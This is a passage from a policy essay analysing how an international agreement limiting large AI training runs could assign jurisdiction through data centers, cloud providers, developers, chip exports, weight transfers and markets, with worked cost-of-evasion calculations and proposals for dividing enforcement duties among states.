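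If the developer instead publishes the weights for free, the Act can still apply. A free download counts as supply when it is part of a commercial activity, and the exemptions for open models largely disappear once a model poses systemic risk. But an order to withdraw the model would not recover copies already downloaded, so M could only forbid companies on its territory from hosting or using them.

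Finally, a developer can sell its model everywhere except the EU. The duties for general-purpose models then do not apply, although the clause on outputs might still cover a product that someone else builds with the model. In the Lagos example, a European official would have to find out which model produced the credit score, and the European lender may be better placed to ask. Okoro and Radeljić expect European customers to demand documents and audit rights from foreign suppliers even when it is unclear whether the Act applies.

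### Withheld and delayed releases

Companies have repeatedly kept AI products out of Europe, or released them late, because of European law:

| Product | What happened | Legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | OpenAI blocked users in Italy for four weeks | Order from the Italian data protection authority |
| Google's Bard, 2023 | It reached the EU almost four months after the United States and the United Kingdom | The Irish data protection authority wanted more information |
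| Meta's Llama models that process images, 2024 | The licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Meta called European regulation unpredictable |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024–2025 | It reached iPhones in the EU about five months after the United States | Apple cited EU competition rules |

These examples show that companies take market rules seriously, but they provide little evidence about how those rules affect training. The disputes were about privacy, competition or regulation in general, and the companies could respond by changing the product or waiting. OpenAI, for instance, returned to Italy after adding privacy information and an age check. None of the four companies is known to have cancelled or shrunk a training run to keep its European customers.

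Meta's licence also had a large exception that let people in the EU use products other companies had built with the excluded models. A similar exception in M would let a banned model reach M's customers through another company's product.

### The worked case under the market rule

M can require evidence about the run before it allows the sale. It could ask for the rental contract and the same records members would need for a split run. Since P is also a member, M could compare the developer's answers with the provider's billing records. If the developer had used a provider from H instead, M would depend much more on documents the developer chose to supply.

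M can also check whether the figures are plausible. Suppose the developer admits that its model has 1 trillion parameters but claims to have trained it with only 10^24 FLOP. By the rule of six operations per parameter and token, the training text was

10^24 / (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^11 tokens

This is less than a sixth of the text used to train Covenant-72B, a much smaller model, so M would have good reason to doubt the claim. The check is less reliable for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, because the developer could have trained on far more text with the same computing power.

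If the evidence is missing, M could put the burden of proof on the developer, as H3 could with a split run. M could presume that a large model was trained above the limit unless the developer proves otherwise.

M can therefore learn a good deal about the run but cannot stop it. If M refuses to let the developer sell there, the developer can still sell in D, H and every other state outside the agreement. The rule prevents the run only if the developer expects the refusal and cares enough about M's customers to train a smaller model instead.

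### How large the market has to be

A simple calculation shows how much M's customers would have to matter. Let V be the worldwide profit the developer expects from the banned model if every state allowed its sale, and W the profit from a smaller, permitted one. Let s be M's share of V. A developer that breaks the limit loses M and earns (1 − s)V, so it does better by obeying if

W > (1 − s)V, or s > 1 − W/V

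| Profit from the permitted model, compared with the banned one | Share of profit that must come from M |
|---|---|
| 90% | More than 10% |
| 70% | More than 30% |
| 50% | More than 50% |
| 20% | More than 80% |

This explains why Italy alone could obtain changes to ChatGPT. A privacy notice costs OpenAI very little, so keeping even a modest market justified adding one. Complying with the limit in the draft agreement would cost far more, because the developer would have to train with a sixtieth of the computing it had planned. If that halved its profits, M would have to account for more than half of what the banned model could earn worldwide for compliance to be worthwhile.

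The EU produces about a sixth of the world's economic output. If profits followed output, the EU alone would deter only developers that expected to earn at least 83% as much from a permitted model. The EU, the United States and China produce about 60% of output, so acting together would lower the figure to 40%. Output is a crude guide to profits, though. American companies such as OpenAI do not offer their chatbots in China, so losing access to the Chinese market would cost them little.

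M's ban also keeps out competitors' noncompliant models, so a developer that obeys can win more customers in M, which raises W. But the developer may expect M to give in after a few months, especially if M's own companies complain that they are falling behind. In that case, it would expect to lose only part of M's share by disobeying.

The developer's home state might also retaliate. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A market state that depends on another country's chips has to take such a threat seriously.

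The calculation also assumes that the developer wants to sell its model. If it wants the model for its own research, or if D's government has paid for the run, s is zero and no market is large enough to deter the developer.

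## Which rule is hardest to evade

The table compares the six connecting factors on the worked case, where D and H are outside the agreement and P and M are members. It also covers the two variants, one where H joins and one where the developer splits the run over three sites and only H3 is a member. The costs and times are rough estimates based on chip prices, construction times and past company moves.

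| Connecting factor | Does it cover the run? | Cost and time to move it outside the agreement | Who can observe it | Who can act before the run ends | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | No. Yes if H joins. One site of three if only H3 is a member | Days if a similar cluster is free in a non-member state, four months or more if somebody has to build one | H, and satellites if the site is above 10 megawatts | H | Runs in non-member states |
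| Provider | Yes, and in both variants if a company from P runs every site | Days or weeks to sign with a provider from H, or about $625 million to buy the chips | The provider, through its billing records | P | Non-member providers, and chips the developer owns |
| Developer | No | Nothing, because D is already outside. From a member state, weeks of paperwork or months of real relocation, depending on the test | D, and providers that check who owns their customers | D | Developers from non-member states |
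| Chip origin | Only if the United States joins and ties its licences to the size of the run | Probably many months to get enough Huawei chips and adapt the software | Chipmakers, exporters and customs officers | The United States, through prosecutions and threats to withhold chips | Other countries' chips, and owners that need no more American ones |
| Destination of the weights | No. After training, if H or H3 is a member | Nothing, because the weights go from H to D | The provider, which sees the size of a transfer | P and H, by blocking the download | Models that never cross a member's border |
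| Market | Only once the developer offers the model in M | The profit from M, but no time | M | Nobody | Models that the developer never sells in M |

The ties that are hard to move mostly give members little direct power over a run. A commercial developer would be very reluctant to lose M's customers or Nvidia's chips, but neither M nor the United States can switch off a cluster in H. The host state and the provider's state can stop a run within hours, but a developer can avoid both fairly easily if another suitable cluster is for rent. An agreement that uses several factors might have both advantages, depending on how it combines the factors.

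### Adding up the cost of evasion

Suppose that all six ties of a planned run initially lead to members, and let c₁ to c₆ be the cost of moving each one out of the agreement's reach. Under an any-factor rule, a single tie to a member is enough to bring the run under the agreement, so the developer has to move all six. Under an all-factor rule, the agreement applies only if every tie leads to a member, so the developer moves whichever is cheapest:

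Any-factor rule: cost of evasion ≈ c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅ + c₆

All-factor rule: cost of evasion = the smallest of c₁ to c₆

In this invented example, moving the weights costs $1 million, the provider $15 million, the data center $20 million, the developer's home state $60 million, the chips $150 million and the market $200 million. Evasion costs $446 million under the any-factor rule, where all six must move, and $1 million under the all-factor rule, where moving the weights is enough.

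An agreement could also require a number of ties between one and six. If it requires two, the developer can leave one tie in place and will choose the one that is most expensive to remove.

| Ties to members needed for the agreement to apply | What the developer has to move | Cost of evasion (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All six ties | $446 million |
| 2 | The five cheapest | $246 million |
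| 3 | The four cheapest | $96 million |
| 4 | The three cheapest | $36 million |
| 5 | The two cheapest | $16 million |
| 6 | The cheapest | $1 million |

If breaking the limit were worth $300 million to the developer, only the any-factor rule would deter it. The amounts would change with different costs, but each extra tie the agreement requires can only make evasion cheaper.

In the worked case, three of the six ties cost nothing to move, because D and H are already outside the member states and the weights never enter one. Replacing the provider would cost the developer $15 million and giving up M would cost $200 million, for a total of $215 million. If the United States joins and adapts its chip licences to the limit, the total rises to $365 million and the developer is deterred. If the developer never planned to sell in M, the totals fall to $15 million without the United States and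 $165 million with it, and neither is enough to deter the developer. The choice of rule matters a lot, but so do the list of members and the purpose of the model.

The sum is only an approximation. A developer can sometimes remove two ties in one step, for example by signing with a company from H that has its own data center there. But the replacements have to be available together. Even if each tie is easy to move alone, very few non-member providers have 20,000 free chips of non-American design at a site in a non-member state. Time does not add up the way money does, because the developer can look for a site, a provider and chips at the same time.

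A developer might also leave a tie in place and hope that no member notices. This is less likely to work when the run has ties to several members. If three members each have a 50% chance of discovering the run, and their chances are independent, the chance that none of them discovers it is one in eight. But members would probably rely on many of the same records, so the chance of going undetected would be higher than that.

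### How the US rule combines its conditions

The US rule of November 2026 is an all-factor rule, because it requires a licence only if all four of its conditions hold. Two of these conditions, the origin of the chips and the developer's home state, are connecting factors. At the invented costs, a Chinese developer would avoid the rule by moving its headquarters for $60 million and would keep using the same chips. It could also avoid the rule by renting fewer than 758 H100s.

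The rule is harder to evade than this suggests. It has no condition about the host state or the provider's nationality, so a developer gains nothing by changing either. Two of its conditions can also each be met in more than one way, so a subsidiary does not help a developer whose parent is in China, and dividing the chips among linked data centers does not get around the threshold.

Two other controls supplement the rule. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) reports guidance of May 31, 2026, under which subsidiaries of companies from the listed countries need a licence to buy advanced chips wherever they operate. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid the controls by having its Singaporean subsidiary buy the chips instead of renting them. Another control requires a licence for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. Since a licence is needed if any of the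 three controls applies, together they resemble an any-factor rule. But all three depend on the origin of the chips, so a developer with enough Huawei chips could probably ignore them.

According to BIS (2026), the November rule is meant to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It therefore makes sense for the rule to apply only when the customer is from a restricted country. A limit on training doesn't need this condition, because a run above the limit is banned for every developer.

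A second technical condition can also open a gap, as in an earlier American rule. Ansari describes the executive order of October 2023 as requiring reports on clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had networks faster than 100 gigabits per second. The 20,000 H100s in the worked case reach only a fifth of that computing threshold. A company with several larger sites could probably have kept them from counting as one cluster by connecting them over slower networks, which are fast enough for newer training methods.

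### The argument for an any-factor rule

The cost argument supports an any-factor rule only if members can use the ties they have. The full argument needs five premises:

1. A developer can usually move one tie at a cost it can bear.
2. Moving every tie costs much more.
3. International law allows several states to regulate the same run.
4. At least one member with a tie can discover a banned run and interrupt it in time.
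5. That member is willing to do so.

There is good evidence that developers can move a single tie, since Chinese companies already rent chips in many countries and from several providers. Moving all of them is probably much harder, because each move leaves fewer options. By the earlier estimates, avoiding American providers more than halves the computing available outside the United States and China, and avoiding Nvidia's chips as well would presumably leave far less.

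The legal premise is sound for the host, the provider and the developer, and for the market once a sale is near, but it is doubtful for the chips.

The premise about timely action is the weakest. In the worked case, only P can interrupt the run, and it loses that power when the developer leaves P's provider. M still has a tie to the run, but it can only threaten to refuse a sale months later. An any-factor rule can therefore make a run illegal in M without making it less likely to finish.

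A member's willingness to enforce the rule is hard to predict. The United States suspended its affiliates rule in a trade deal, and a member might similarly overlook a run by a friendly state's developer. An any-factor rule reduces this risk somewhat, because every member with a tie to the run would have to overlook it.

### Objections and replies

An any-factor rule gives more governments authority over each run, which could mean more conflicts, but the rule that any order to stop prevails would settle most of them. Mistaken orders are a bigger problem. If four states could each stop a run, and each wrongly stopped 2% of lawful runs, a lawful run would have about an 8% chance of being stopped (1 − 0.98^4). Quick review and compensation would reduce the damage, but developers would still have to plan for interruptions.

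Harmless customers would also face more paperwork. A university that rents chips abroad might have to satisfy officials in the host state, the provider's state and its own. Members could avoid most of this paperwork by accepting a single declaration for each run. Providers that fear penalties may still turn away customers who look complicated, especially small foreign companies with unclear owners. But the number of customers affected depends mainly on the size limit, regardless of how many ties to a state count.

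Another fair objection is that an unenforced law is worth little, and that an agreement full of such laws would look stronger than it is. The best reply is to give each member only duties it can perform. M would have to check models before they are sold and refuse the banned ones, but it would not breach the agreement if a developer in D started a run.

Non-members may resent rules they had no part in making. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported in November 2026, and analysts warn that tighter scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth. Malaysia's prime minister accepted the American rule for American companies but rejected limits on other investors, The Straits Times reported.

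The Malaysian response suggests that members should work through their own companies where they can. An order from P to its own provider is easier for H to accept than a condition that applies to every American chip in H. Members could reserve chip controls for hosts that knowingly shelter banned runs.

Dependence on the United States is the hardest objection to answer. If the United States left, the provider and chip ties would both lose much of their value, because American companies dominate both markets. The host, developer and market ties would survive, but in the worked case only the market tie leads to a member. Ansari also warns that controls built on the concentration of chipmaking will work only for a limited time, since that concentration may not last. An any-factor rule depends less on the United States than a rule based only on chips, but it would still be much weaker without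 US membership.

### One responsible state

One alternative to an any-factor rule is to choose a single connecting factor and make one state responsible for each run, as states did for collisions at sea after *Lotus*. The provider would know whose orders to follow, and the other members could tell which state was at fault if nobody acted. Under an any-factor rule, three members with ties to a run might each wait for another to act.

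If a rule relies on one tie to a country, a developer would need to move only that tie to evade it. At the invented costs, evading a rule based on the data center would cost $20 million, and evading one based on the provider would cost $15 million. A rule based on the market would cost more to evade, but it wouldn't apply to a developer with no plans to sell.

An agreement can get most of the clarity without the gap if any tie to a member brings a run under the agreement and a fixed order decides which member leads. The host state is the natural first choice because it controls the site. If it is not a member, the lead would pass to the provider's state, then the developer's state, then the market state. Every other member with a tie to the run could still order a temporary pause.

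In the worked case, P would lead. If H joined, H would lead instead and P would help by closing the account. The three-site variant needs an exception to this order. H3 controls only one site, while P's provider may control all three, so P should lead. The exception should apply whenever another member can stop more of the run than the member that would normally lead.

The lead state would need a short deadline, because a run like the one in the worked case passes the limit within two days. If the lead state did not respond within perhaps 12 hours, the next member in the order would have to act.

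### Certifying whole countries

A different approach avoids assigning each run to a state. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or projects. To be certified, a country would have to adopt and enforce adequate rules on AI. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries and refuse to export specialized chips to those countries.

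Certification could require a country to enforce both trade bans. A country that wanted to keep trading with the group would then have to apply the same bans to outsiders, so outsiders would lose more trade with each new member. Trager, Kreps and Harack think a few major states could start the organization (*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*).

The proposal borrows from international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The money-laundering body, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), publishes a *grey list* (2026) of countries with weak controls that have promised to fix them by agreed deadlines and accept closer monitoring until they do. Stan reported possible US penalties for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, a similar threat by a single state.

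In the worked case, D and H would be uncertified. Members would stop selling chips to H, which would make the next cluster harder to build but would not affect the 20,000 chips already there. M would refuse the model and goods that contain it. Depending on how members read "supply chain", the ban might also cover a drug or a machine part that the developer designed with the model. Certification could therefore discourage some internal uses that the ordinary market rule misses. But it would be very hard to prove that a company used a particular model to design a machine part.

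Certification is also slow. The run takes 90 days, but a country can lose its certificate only after someone has examined its laws and given it a chance to respond. The penalty would fall on all of D's exporters of AI products, most of whom have nothing to do with the run. Large members might also protect their allies from a bad assessment.

Certification still requires connecting factors. Before the organization can judge whether P enforces the limit properly, it must decide whether P is responsible for data centers its cloud companies run abroad or only for those on its own territory. If the standard is purely territorial, P can be certified while its provider hosts the run in H. Certification therefore works best together with an any-factor rule, which can define what a member must control, while certification can give non-members a reason to accept the same duties.

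### Dividing the duties

An agreement could give each member duties that match its powers:

| Member | Before the run | If a banned run starts | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Register large clusters and admit inspectors | Have the account closed, or cut the power | Secure the copies of the weights on its territory |
| Provider state | Make providers identify customers and refuse large runs without a declaration | Order the provider to suspend access and block outgoing weights | Keep the billing records and share them |
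| Developer state | Require approval for large runs anywhere in the world | Order the developer to stop at every site | Prevent the developer from using or transferring the model |
| Market state | Announce that it will refuse models from banned runs | Share what it learns from the developer | Require evidence about training before any sale |
| State that controls chip exports | Make suppliers check how data centers will use the chips | Withhold new chips from the data center | Pass on licence records |

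Chip licences already place some of these duties on data centers. Conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026 for certain exports require buyers to screen remote users, and require licence applicants to list users from China, Russia and six other places. An agreement could also use chip licences to require declarations of training runs, even from providers in non-member states.

The article that triggers the duties has to be broader than the one in Scher and colleagues' draft. It could require a member to use its powers against any run above the limit if part of the computing takes place on its territory, if one of its companies orders the run or supplies computing for it, or if somebody offers the resulting model on its market. This wording would settle whether P's provider "conducts" the run and whether a run in three countries takes place in any of them.

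With these duties in force, P's provider would have to ask the developer in the worked case for a declaration before signing the contract. The developer could not truthfully describe a permitted run, so the provider would refuse. If a provider in H then offered similar chips, P would have no further power over the run. The outcome would depend on whether that provider feared losing American chips and whether the developer cared about customers in M. An any-factor rule makes this move harder but does not prevent it while both D and H stay out.

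### The run that no factor reaches

Suppose the developer is from D, owns a data center there, fills it with chips that a company in D designed and manufactured, and uses the finished model only for its own work. There is no separate provider, the weights never leave, and nobody sells the model. Every cost in the sum is zero, so the any-factor rule and the all-factor rule give the same result.

China could probably carry out a training run without imported chips today, but few other countries could. This is based on the estimated capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

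Governments are also likely to exempt such runs from ordinary AI law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it studied. Any rules that apply instead are often unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether they exist. Trager and colleagues likewise exclude AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

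Members could still try to find the run. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes five methods that do not need the suspected state's consent: satellite images, monitoring of electricity use, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Customs data would reveal little about chips made in D, and payments within D would be hard to trace from abroad. D could also put the data center underground, release its heat into a lake or river, or build it inside a power plant to hide its electricity use.

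Even if members found the building, they might not know what it was for. Ansari notes that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study measures how often such methods raise false alarms. An engineer who worked on the run could tell them much more. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Members would have no penalty to share, so they would have to pay the engineer from their own budgets and perhaps offer a safe place to live.

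Even if members found the run, they would not have the power to stop it. They could offer D something in exchange for joining, or threaten it with trade restrictions, but no order to a company would help. So if a state can make its own advanced chips, whether it is a member matters more than the choice of connecting factor.
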